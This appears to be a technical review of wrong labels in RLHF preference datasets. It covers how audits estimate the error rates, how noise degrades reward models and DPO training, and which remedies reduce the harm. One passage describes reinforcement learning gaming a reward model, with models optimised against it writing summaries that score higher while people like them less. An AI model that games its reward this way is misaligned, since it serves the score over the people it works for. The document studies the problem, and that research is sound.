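As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel their validation pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4 per cent of the 500 pairs that the reward models contradicted most strongly, 54.4 per cent of pairs with a score gap near zero, and 95.6 per cent of the 500 pairs they supported most strongly. Strong contradictions are therefore much better evidence of a wrong label than weak ones. If the training pairs are similar, GPT-4 would disagree with between 46 and 84 per cent of the labels in the flagged quarter, or 11 to 21 per cent of all labels. It would also disagree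 with some labels that the reward models accepted.

Reward models trained only on the lowest-scoring fifth of the data did worse than chance on the validation set. This confirms that those labels conflict with the rest of the dataset, but they may reflect minority preferences rather than errors.

### What the 6 and 39 per cent measure

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the noise in five public datasets:

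| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

They used Cleanlab, an open-source program that flags examples where a classifier confidently predicts a different label. Nobody checked whether the flagged labels were actually wrong. Cleanlab's method also assumes that mistakes are equally likely on all examples with the same true label, but Pan and colleagues argue that in preference data the chance of a mistake depends on the example.

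The 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF appear to be single answers, because the training set has exactly half as many pairs (160,800). If so, the classifier predicted from each answer alone whether it was "chosen" or "rejected", which can make correct labels look wrong. Suppose every label is right and a classifier rates each answer as good or bad. It contradicts the "rejected" label when both answers in a pair are good, and the "chosen" label when both are bad. If 78 per cent of pairs are like this, it contradicts 39 per cent of the labels, although none is wrong. Cleanlab's rule is more selective, but it has the same problem.

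The labels for HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF came from ratings of individual answers. Pan and colleagues split the ratings for helpfulness, overall quality or severity of harm into two classes at a threshold. A classifier can reasonably predict such a label from one answer. The divide between low and high figures therefore matches the divide between ratings and choices better than the divide between AI and human labels. People rated HelpSteer, and its figure is lower than that of the AI-rated UltraFeedback.

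The prediction errors that Pan and colleagues report imply that the split also put about nine in ten HelpSteer labels and nearly three quarters of UltraFeedback labels into the same class. A classifier can match most of these labels just by favouring that class.

A low figure doesn't show that GPT-4's ratings are accurate. If GPT-4 consistently overrates confident but false answers, a classifier can learn to do the same, and Cleanlab won't flag the errors. Models also often agree with one another more than with people. When Dsouza and Kovatchev derived labels from the probabilities that small language models gave to each answer, most of the model pairs they compared had a kappa above 0.8, but the models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Pan and colleagues nonetheless cite the low figures to justify treating the three datasets as ground truth in their experiments.

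### Where the 191 errors come from

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for labels in HH-RLHF that clash with the labels on similar prompts. For each pair, they showed Qwen3.5-9B the conversation and both answers, and recorded the probability it gave to the answer that people had chosen. They then repeated this 15 times, each time adding as an example one of the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts, along with its label. A pair's score is the average change in log probability, relative to its neighbours' scores.

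The 450 flagged pairs, out of 8,552 in the test set, had the most extreme scores in either direction. A very low score means that Qwen assigns the label a lower probability after being given examples of how people labelled similar pairs. A very high score usually means that Qwen's probability for the label was so low before the examples that they could only raise it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that had lowered the label's probability most, and judged whether either label was objectively wrong. It was instructed not to count close calls as errors. In one confirmed error, a user who has been drinking asks about driving, and the label favours a reply that suggests trying to drive as a test over one that suggests a bus or an Uber.

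Gemini confirmed 191 errors, but some were in the labels of neighbouring pairs. In the test set, the flagged pair's own label was wrong in 31.5 per cent of cases, compared with 18.4 per cent for random pairs. In the training set, the rates were 32.4 per cent for flagged pairs and 14.9 per cent for 1,490 random pairs.

The random pairs are a better guide to the whole dataset than the flagged ones, which were chosen because they looked suspicious. The larger random sample implied an error rate of 14.9 per cent, and a smaller one of 350 training pairs gave 19.7 per cent. Dividing the 191 errors by all 8,552 test pairs gives only 2.2 per cent, but this leaves out errors in unflagged pairs. In the training set, the flags covered 5.3 per cent of pairs, and 32.4 per cent of those had wrong labels. The flags therefore identified wrong labels on 1.7 per cent of all training pairs, about a ninth of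 the rate implied by the larger random sample.

Even so, 14.9 per cent is only the share that Gemini marked as wrong. Gemini was shown each random pair beside the neighbour that contradicted it most, which may have made it more likely to mark the label as wrong. Its instructions also ranked harmlessness above helpfulness, while Anthropic's crowd workers had judged the two separately and largely by their own standards. Some labels that Gemini rejected may therefore have been right under the workers' instructions.

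Song and colleagues also audited HelpSteer2, where people had given 8,433 answers the top score for helpfulness. Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 18 of the 70 flagged comparisons between a top-rated answer and a similar low-rated one, and in four of 70 comparisons without a flag. In one case, an answer with apparently invented academic references got 4 out of 4, while an answer with similar faults got 1. If raters often give high scores to polished answers with invented content, an audit like Cleanlab's may miss the mistake.

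### Three arbitrators and their disagreements

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 also judged the same flagged test pairs. Any two of the three arbitrators agreed 60 to 68 per cent of the time on whether a comparison contained a wrong label, and all three agreed on 48 per cent of comparisons. Gemini found a wrong label in 38.4 per cent of them, Llama in 35.0 per cent and Claude in 25.2 per cent.

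At those rates, two arbitrators would agree by chance 53 to 57 per cent of the time, and all three would agree by chance about 33 per cent of the time. Kappa is therefore between about 0.1 and about 0.3.

The arbitrators must often have objected to different labels, so how strict each one is can't be the main reason for the differences, although Song and colleagues say it is. If Claude had only been stricter than Gemini, it would have confirmed a subset of Gemini's errors, and the two would have agreed on about 87 per cent of comparisons. Gemini and Llama would have agreed on about 97 per cent if they had differed only in strictness.

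At least two of the three arbitrators confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. Three other models, two Qwen and one Gemma, chose between the answers. They rejected the human choice on 87 to 95 per cent of those 38 pairs, compared with 35 to 39 per cent of the whole test set. But they also rejected it on 53 to 61 per cent of the flagged pairs that Gemini had cleared. Part of their agreement with the arbitrators must therefore come from how the pairs were selected, and part may come from preferences that language models share, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

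When Gemini, the arbitrator, judged 99 of the training comparisons again, nine of its verdicts changed, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable.

### Why the estimates for HH-RLHF differ

The audits don't count the same thing:

| Audit | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 39% | Single answers whose label a classifier contradicts |
| Wang and colleagues | 25% | Training pairs that ten reward models, on average, contradict |
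| Song and colleagues, random test pairs | 18% | Labels that Gemini calls objectively wrong |
| Song and colleagues, random training pairs | 15% | Labels that Gemini calls objectively wrong |

Toss-ups, pairs in which neither answer is better, probably account for much of the gap between the reward models and Gemini. For example, toss-ups might make up 30 per cent of a dataset, and people might have mislabelled a tenth of the remaining pairs. A model that always identifies the better answer, and picks at random when there is none, would disagree with the labels on half of the toss-ups and all of the mislabelled pairs, or 22 per cent of the dataset. An arbitrator that ignores toss-ups and makes no mistakes would count only the mislabelled pairs, which are 7 per cent of the dataset.

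HH-RLHF seems to contain many pairs of similar answers. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) measured the similarity within each pair and found many more near-matches in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. They also flipped 30 per cent of the training labels in four datasets. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF kept 79 to 93 per cent of their usual accuracy, and those trained on UltraFeedback kept 93 to 95 per cent. As they flipped more labels, the models' predictions moved towards 50 per cent faster on HH-RLHF than on most of the other data.

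These two signs may mean that HH-RLHF had more noise to begin with, but answers of similar quality could produce the same result without any wrong labels. The signs also conflict for the Chatbot Arena data, where predictions moved towards 50 per cent as quickly as on HH-RLHF but accuracy held up about as well as on UltraFeedback. The experiment doesn't provide an error rate for any of the four datasets.

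Some limits on the error rate hold whether or not models and people make the same mistakes. If every pair has a better answer, and a model with error rate e disagrees with a share d of the labels, the share of wrong labels, q, must satisfy

|d − e| ≤ q ≤ d + e

Meta's helpfulness model disagreed with 28 per cent of HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels. If the model is wrong on 10 per cent of those pairs, between 18 and 38 per cent of the labels are wrong. If its mistakes are also independent of the labellers', at most 28 per cent of the labels are wrong. For 39 per cent to be wrong, more than half of the model's mistakes would have to fall on pairs that people mislabelled. That is possible for a model trained partly on Anthropic's labels, but Cleanlab's flags on single answers are weak evidence that it happened.

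The lower limit is much less useful. All three arbitrators confirmed errors on 0.4 per cent of the test pairs, and at least two did so on 1.4 per cent, but they examined only the flagged pairs and their neighbours. To raise this limit, people would have to check a random sample, with a separate verdict for pairs in which neither answer is better.

The evidence doesn't support even a rough range for the share of UltraFeedback's labels that are wrong. Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with those of three students, but the comparison covered only 100 of the dataset's pairs and didn't test the ratings behind its labels.

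## How much do wrong labels harm a trained model, and what reduces the harm?

Random mistakes in preference labels do little harm when they are rare, but a great deal as their share approaches one half. In the best-known experiment, raising the share of wrong labels by ten percentage points lowered a model's win rate by less than ten points when under 30 per cent of labels were wrong, and by 20 to 30 points when over 40 per cent were. Most remedies help against random mistakes but do little about mistakes that many labellers share, which are harder to deal with because extra labels repeat them.

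### How random mistakes weaken the signal

Suppose that every pair has a better answer and that a random share f of the labels favours the worse one. Score each label +1 if it favours the better answer and −1 if it favours the worse. The average score is then

(1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f

If a right label counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, having 20 wrong labels in 100 lowers the average from 1 to 0.6. The random scatter of the labels doesn't shrink with the average. Averaging n labels reduces scatter only by a factor of √n, so if a fraction f of the labels are wrong, a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels for the same certainty.

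| Wrong labels | Average signal | Labels needed | What 100,000 labels are worth | Estimated loss of reward-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times as many | 64,000 | 0.7 points |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 36,000 | 1.6 points |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times | 16,000 | 2.9 points |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 4,000 | 5.1 points |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times | 1,000 | 7.3 points |

The last column uses a result from Stiennon and colleagues, whose reward models gained about 1.1 points of accuracy each time the number of training pairs doubled. Going from 10 to 20 per cent wrong labels loses less accuracy than one doubling adds, while going from 30 to 40 per cent loses as much as two doublings add. The column is only a rough guide, because Stiennon and colleagues measured the gain between 8,000 and 64,000 pairs, with labels that already contained mistakes.

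With enough data, random mistakes in fewer than half the labels don't change which answer a reward model prefers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, simulated a single pair with a known better answer and flipped 20 per cent of its labels. An ordinary reward model converged to an 80 per cent probability for the better answer, so it still preferred that answer, but too weakly.

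### Gao and colleagues' experiment

Gao and colleagues trained language models on labels whose error rate they had set themselves. They used two tasks, summaries of Reddit posts and helpful replies from Anthropic's data. For each task they prepared a starting model with 770 million parameters and a much larger reward model, with 11 billion, which they called the gold model. The starting model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped at random into four pairs. The gold model's scores determined the correct label for each pair, and they then corrupted the labels in one of three ways:

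- **Random:** flip every label with the same probability.
- **Stochastic:** draw each label from the Bradley-Terry formula, after dividing the difference in scores by a number γ. A larger γ makes the labels more random.
- **Gaussian:** add a random amount, drawn from a bell curve, to each answer's score, and label the pair by the altered scores.

The stochastic and Gaussian methods put most of the wrong labels on pairs with similar scores. At the setting that gave 20 per cent noise on summaries (γ = 0.9), a pair whose scores differed by half a point had a 36 per cent chance of a wrong label, compared with 3 per cent for a pair whose scores differed by three points.

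They tuned each method to give noise rates from 5 to 50 per cent and trained the starting model on the labels with DPO. The win rate was the share of new prompts on which the gold model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's. They repeated each experiment five to ten times.

Below 30 per cent noise, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 per cent, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The highest noise rate in the experiment was 50 per cent, where labels are pure chance, so the often-quoted drop of 30 points describes the step from labels slightly better than chance to labels no better than chance. At 45 per cent noise, the trained models still beat the starting model more than half the time, but at 50 per cent they did worse than it.

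Gao and colleagues found that the three kinds of noise did about equal harm at the same rate, and concluded that the rate matters more than the type. This holds for the types they tested, none of which favours a particular kind of answer.

The gold model, which was trained on human preference pairs, both supplied the correct labels and judged the results. Zero noise therefore means full agreement with the gold model, which may differ from what people prefer. If the gold model overrates long summaries, for example, its "clean" labels would teach the trained model to write long summaries, and the win rate would rise as a result. The reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained had such a bias. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for human judges.

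At γ = 1, the stochastic method is a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry formula. Interpolation between the published settings gives this labeller a disagreement rate with the gold model of about 21 per cent on summary pairs and 29 per cent on chat pairs. Both rates fall within the 20 to 40 per cent estimate that motivated the experiment.

Wang and colleagues found the same acceleration with a different judge, GPT-5. They randomly flipped 20 or 40 per cent of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and in Reddit summary pairs, then trained two small language models with DPO and used ordinary reward models to pick the best of 20 answers. Across these eight comparisons, flipping the first 20 per cent of labels lowered the win rate by 1.7 to 8.5 points. Flipping another 20 per cent lowered it by a further 7.3 to 12.9 points, and this second drop was larger than the first in every comparison.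 The original labels also contained mistakes, so the true error rates were higher than the flip rates. If 15 per cent were wrong at the start, flipping 20 or 40 per cent would bring the error rate to 29 or 43 per cent.

### Mistakes that labellers share

If every labeller wrongly prefers the longer, more confident answer on the same fifth of pairs, there are no correct labels on similar pairs to cancel the mistakes. A reward model trained on a million such labels will still be wrong on a fifth of pairs, and it will assign higher probability to the wrong answers than a model trained on fewer labels.

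Reinforcement learning can then increase the harm from wrong labels, because it trains the language model to give whatever answers score highest. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models to optimise an early reward model's scores more and more strongly. People liked the summaries better at first, but then less and less, until higher scores went with summaries that people liked less. Any reward model has some errors that this training can exploit, and collecting more labels won't remove an error that comes from a mistake labellers share.

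Xu and colleagues tested mistakes that depend on the pair. They flipped the pairs that a formula picked out from features such as the length of the answers. They then trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on HH Golden, a dataset whose chosen and rejected answers are easy to tell apart. With ordinary DPO, the results were:

| Labels flipped | Errors on unaltered test pairs | Win rate against the starting model |
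|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 16.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 41.4% | 26.9% |

The error rate on test pairs rose at almost the same rate as the share of flipped labels. The flipped pairs had features in common, so the model could learn when to prefer the worse answer. Random flips should have raised the error rate far less on such an easy task.

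The collapse in win rate is harder to interpret. On UltraFeedback, flipping labels also made the model much worse at picking the better answer, but its win rate with 40 per cent of labels flipped was 64.4 per cent, against 67.0 per cent with the original labels. A model can evidently get much worse at ranking two given answers without getting much worse at writing good ones.

### Two comparisons between AI labels

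Lee and colleagues tested whether labels that agree more with people also lead to better summaries. PaLM 2 matched human labels on 76.1 per cent of summary pairs with a short prompt, and on 78.0 per cent with detailed criteria and written reasoning. They trained one summarising model on each set of labels. People preferred the summaries from the model trained on the second set 59 per cent of the time, or 55 per cent after an adjustment for length.

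A gain of 1.9 points in agreement seems too small to explain this. If the human labels are right, the gain is equivalent to having about 15 per cent more labels, which should add only about 0.2 points of reward-model accuracy. But the reward model trained on the labels with higher agreement was less accurate, matching people on 74.2 per cent of held-out pairs, against 77.9 per cent for the other. The detailed prompt asked the labeller to consider coherence, accuracy and coverage, so it may have changed which mistakes the labels contained as well as how many. Lee and colleagues caution that they compared only two models.

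In another of their experiments, a much larger gap in agreement made less difference. The smallest PaLM 2 model disagreed with people about 15 percentage points more often than the largest did. A model trained on the smallest model's labels wrote summaries that beat the starting model's 68 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for one trained on the largest model's labels. That difference could be due to chance, and after the adjustment for length both figures were 59 per cent. The agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to how good the trained model will be, at least within this range.

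### When dropping pairs helps

Dropping doubtful pairs raises the average quality of the labels but leaves fewer of them. Whether this helps depends on how concentrated the mistakes are in those pairs. In both rows below, 22.5 per cent of 100,000 labels are wrong, and a developer considers dropping the closer half of the pairs. "Worth" means the number of perfect labels that would give the same signal.

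| Wrong labels among close pairs | Wrong labels among clear pairs | Worth of all the labels | Worth of the clear half alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 30,000 | 41,000 |
| 30% | 15% | 30,000 | 25,000 |

In the first case the close pairs add little but noise, and the developer should drop them. In the second they are worth keeping. The two choices break even when the close half's average signal is about 41 per cent of the clear half's. This assumes that every label counts equally in training and that the model learns the same thing from both kinds of pair.

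Gao and colleagues tested filtering under favourable conditions, using the difference between the two gold scores to give each pair a confidence between 50 and 100 per cent, then dropping pairs below a threshold. With stochastic or Gaussian noise, a threshold of 80 per cent improved the win rate at every noise rate on both tasks, even though it removed more than half the pairs. These types of noise affect mainly close pairs, so the filter removed many of the mistakes. The filter did not help with random flips, which are equally common on close and clear pairs. A threshold of 99 per cent made results worse under every type of noise, because too little data remained.

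Stiennon and colleagues filtered real labels, which generally made their reward models less accurate. They asked labellers how confident they were in each choice, and set a confidence threshold for each labeller above which the choices should match the researchers' 80 per cent of the time. Labels below the threshold were less useful than those above it, but training on them still helped. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

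The break-even point may explain this. Labellers matched researchers on about 73 per cent of all pairs. If half the labels were above the threshold, the other half must have matched on about 66 per cent. The lower half's signal would then be 0.32, against 0.60 for the upper half. That is 53 per cent as strong, which is enough to make those labels worth keeping. The researchers' random mistakes reduce both signals by the same proportion, so the ratio doesn't change.

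The two filters also used very different information. Gao and colleagues used the same model to produce the correct labels, measure how close each pair was, and evaluate the result. A developer with real data has no such model. A labeller's confidence is a weaker substitute, since a labeller who has missed an error may be quite sure of their choice.

A reward model may also learn too little from pairs on which everybody agrees. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) drew four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from the pairs in OpenAI's summary data that several people had labelled. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a range of agreement levels, and one was chosen at random. The reward model trained on the range of levels was the most accurate on 1,267 test pairs. The one trained on low agreement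 was clearly the worst, as expected, because its training set included pairs like one on which 22 people split 11 to 11, where any label is arbitrary.

The choice of pairs also affected which qualities the reward models learned. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The high-agreement model tracked factual consistency best, with a rank correlation of 0.75 against 0.35 for the model trained on the spread. The model trained on the spread did better on relevance (0.74 against 0.51) and coherence (0.54 against 0.35). Dropping every disputed pair could therefore leave a reward model that detects factual errors but is worse at judging whether a summary covers what matters.

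### Several labels per pair, or more pairs?

If labellers make independent mistakes on 17 per cent of pairs, a majority of three is wrong on about 8 per cent. But the same effort could have produced one label each for three pairs. By the signal calculation, 100,000 labels on separate pairs are worth about 44,000 perfect ones, while using three labels per pair on a third as many pairs reduces that to about 24,000. Labelling new pairs is better at every error rate, though the advantage shrinks as mistakes become more common. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair to get through as many pairs as possible.

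This argument holds only if new pairs are cheap to produce, which is usually true for developers because a language model writes the answers. Repeated labels are still valuable on test pairs, where a wrong label distorts every later comparison. They also show which pairs people disagree on.

A developer who knows that a pair is close can train on a soft label, a probability such as 60 per cent in place of a plain "A is better". If a label gives answer A the probability t, and Δ is A's lead in score, the penalty becomes

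−t log σ(Δ) − (1 − t) log σ(−Δ)

If the model correctly scores A two points above B, a plain label for B pulls the scores towards B with a slope of 0.88. A soft label that gives B 60 per cent pulls with a slope of 0.48, so it does about half as much damage as the plain one. This fits Anthropic's finding that soft labels worked better than rounded ones.

The probabilities help only if they differ from pair to pair. Label smoothing gives every chosen answer the same probability, say 90 per cent, so it cannot separate doubtful pairs from clear ones. In tests by Wang and colleagues, DPO with label smoothing had average win rates of 70.7 and 63.6 per cent on the two language models, slightly below plain DPO's 71.4 and 65.9 per cent.

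### Sending hard pairs to people

Gooding and Mansoor say that pairs with an obvious difference, such as one ungrammatical summary, are easy to label, and that human labels are most useful for qualities like factual correctness. This suggests leaving the easy pairs to an AI labeller and paying people to label the rest, though they didn't test this.

By a rough estimate from Lee and colleagues' figures, having people label the hardest summary pairs would cut overall disagreement with the human reference labels from 22 to about 19 per cent and triple the average cost per pair, from 6 to about 18 cents. The estimate assumes that people label the 18 per cent of pairs on which the largest PaLM 2 model probably did little better than guess, and that they disagree with the reference labels on 35 per cent of these because the pairs are hard. It uses Lee and colleagues' 2023 prices of 6 cents for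 an AI label and 67 cents for a human one.

If the mistakes are random, the money would be better spent on more AI labels. The improvement is equivalent to having about 19 per cent more labels, and the same money would buy three times as many from the AI labeller. Paying people makes more sense where the AI labeller is consistently wrong, because more of its labels would repeat the mistake. The AI labeller may be confident about all of those pairs, so to find them a developer would also need to have people check a random sample of its confident verdicts.

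Simply pooling human and AI labels to train a reward model did not help in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The resulting summaries beat the starting model's 71 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent using human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Training formulas that expect wrong labels

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, general precautions against overfitting did little to reduce the harm from noisy labels. Keeping the model closer to its starting point generally did not help, and sometimes lowered the win rate. Increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made results significantly worse.

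Other researchers have built the possibility of a wrong label into the training formula. Wang and colleagues use the same two-stage model as Xu and colleagues, in which a label may flip after the person has chosen, but with a single flip rate, η, for all pairs. If the labelled answer leads by Δ, the penalty is

−log[(exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)], where a = η/(1 − η)

The change matters most for labels that strongly contradict the model's scores. When the model scores the labelled answer four points below the other, the ordinary penalty has a slope of 0.98, close to its maximum. With η set to 20 per cent, the slope falls to 0.05, so the label has little effect on training. This protects the model from isolated mistakes once it has learned what most labels favour, but not from mistakes that labellers share, because it will have learned those too.

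The table shows win rates (in per cent) against the starting model for Llama-3.2-3B, one of the two models in the paper's main tests. UDPO is the paper's corrected version of DPO. rDPO corrects for an assumed flip rate in a different way, and Dr.DPO gives unreliable pairs less influence. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two answers and does not correct for flipped labels.

| Method | Chat, original labels | Chat, 20% flipped | Chat, 40% flipped | Summaries, original labels | Summaries, 20% flipped | Summaries, 40% flipped |
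|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr.DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

With 40 per cent of labels flipped, UDPO recovered most of what DPO lost. Its gain on the original labels is harder to attribute to correcting real mistakes. On summaries it beat DPO by 14 points, but so did IPO, which does not correct for wrong labels, so ordinary DPO may have suited that dataset badly. On UltraFeedback, with its original labels and two larger models, UDPO beat DPO by 9 and 4 points, while Dr.DPO gained less than half a point.

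The correction also treats minority tastes as mistakes, because Wang and colleagues assume that everyone would prefer the same answer if nobody erred. With η set to 40 per cent, any pair on which at least 60 per cent of people prefer one answer counts as unanimous. Wang and colleagues say that η can safely be set too high, and they present this as an advantage. That may be true for answers that can be checked, but when the choice is between a short reply and a detailed one, setting η too high hides a real difference in what readers prefer.

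Xu and colleagues estimate the chance that each pair's label is flipped from the pair's length and other features, and update that estimate along with the language model. On HH Golden with 40 per cent of labels flipped, their method had a win rate of 78.6 per cent, compared with 26.9 per cent for DPO. But they generated the flips with the same type of formula that the method fits. On the original labels, the method brought little or no gain over DPO, with win rates of 88.7 against 87.0 per cent on HH Golden and 66.9 against 67.0 per cent on UltraFeedback, each measured on 1,000 prompts.

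*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) allows for ties as well as flipped labels. During training, the method compares the lead the model gives the labelled answer with the recent average lead. A lead far above the average counts as support for the label, one far below it as a sign of a flip, and one near it as weak evidence either way. The method then mixes three updates in proportion to this evidence. One favours the labelled answer, one favours the other answer, and one draws their scores together. Training starts with ordinary DPO so that the model has learned something before the method begins to override labels.

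Cho and colleagues tested the method on original labels, artificial flips and artificial ties:

- **All tests together:** across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it beat ordinary DPO 60.5 per cent of the time on average. The next-best method, rDPO, managed 55.5 per cent.
- **Artificial flips:** with 30 per cent of labels flipped, it still beat a DPO model trained on the original labels 61.9 per cent of the time, on a benchmark of 80 prompts.
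- **Artificial ties:** when they replaced 30 per cent of the pairs with equally rated answers, its lead over DPO on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points.

A reward model judged most of these comparisons. For one model trained on UltraFeedback, it gave the method win rates of 76.9 and 61.4 per cent on two benchmarks. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave lower win rates of 61.3 per cent on the first benchmark and 56.8 per cent on a sample of the second, where an older method, ROPO, scored 56.5 per cent. Some of the apparent gain may therefore reflect the reward model's biases.

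The method also overrules far more labels than were flipped. With 5 per cent of labels flipped, it gave about 27 per cent of its total weight to the "flip" explanation. Some of the other labels were presumably wrong too, but Cho and colleagues warn against reading the weights as an audit of the data. On MultiPref, the average weight for a tie was 8.1 per cent on unanimous pairs and 10.0 per cent on pairs that most people called ties. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to identify individual ties. Cho and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may fail when the model and its starting version share systematic errors.

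### Correcting the labels

Song and colleagues tried to repair the real mistakes that their audit had found in HH-RLHF. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on four versions of the training set. They left the first unchanged. In the second, they deleted the labels that the arbitrator, Gemini, had confirmed as wrong. In the third, they reversed 2,890 labels and deleted 974 pairs in which both answers were faulty. In the fourth, they skipped the arbitrator and deleted all 8,344 pairs with suspicious scores.

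| Training set | Accuracy on all test pairs | Accuracy on 142 corrected test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| Confirmed errors reversed or deleted | 69.0% | 70.4% |
| All suspicious pairs deleted | 68.8% | 72.5% |

The best result on the corrected pairs is 3.5 points above the baseline, or five pairs out of 142. Song and colleagues trained each version from scratch only once or twice. In a better-controlled test, they repeated the last fifth of training five times for each version. Every model trained on the repaired data scored higher on the corrected pairs than every model trained on the unchanged data, by 3.6 points on average. Repairing the data therefore seems to have a real but small benefit.

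The signal calculation predicts a small benefit, because the repairs affected only 2.4 per cent of the training pairs. If 15 per cent of labels were wrong before the repairs, about 12.6 per cent were still wrong afterwards, an improvement equivalent to adding about 14 per cent more labels.

The model trained on the unrepaired data also did not learn many of the mistakes. By the end of training, it favoured the labelled answer on only 41 per cent of the pairs with confirmed errors, compared with 71 per cent of clean ones. The correct labels on similar pairs had outweighed the wrong ones. But the audit looked for labels that conflict with those on similar pairs, and wrong labels of this kind are the easiest for correct ones to outweigh. If most labellers had made the same mistake on similar pairs, the audit would have found no conflict.
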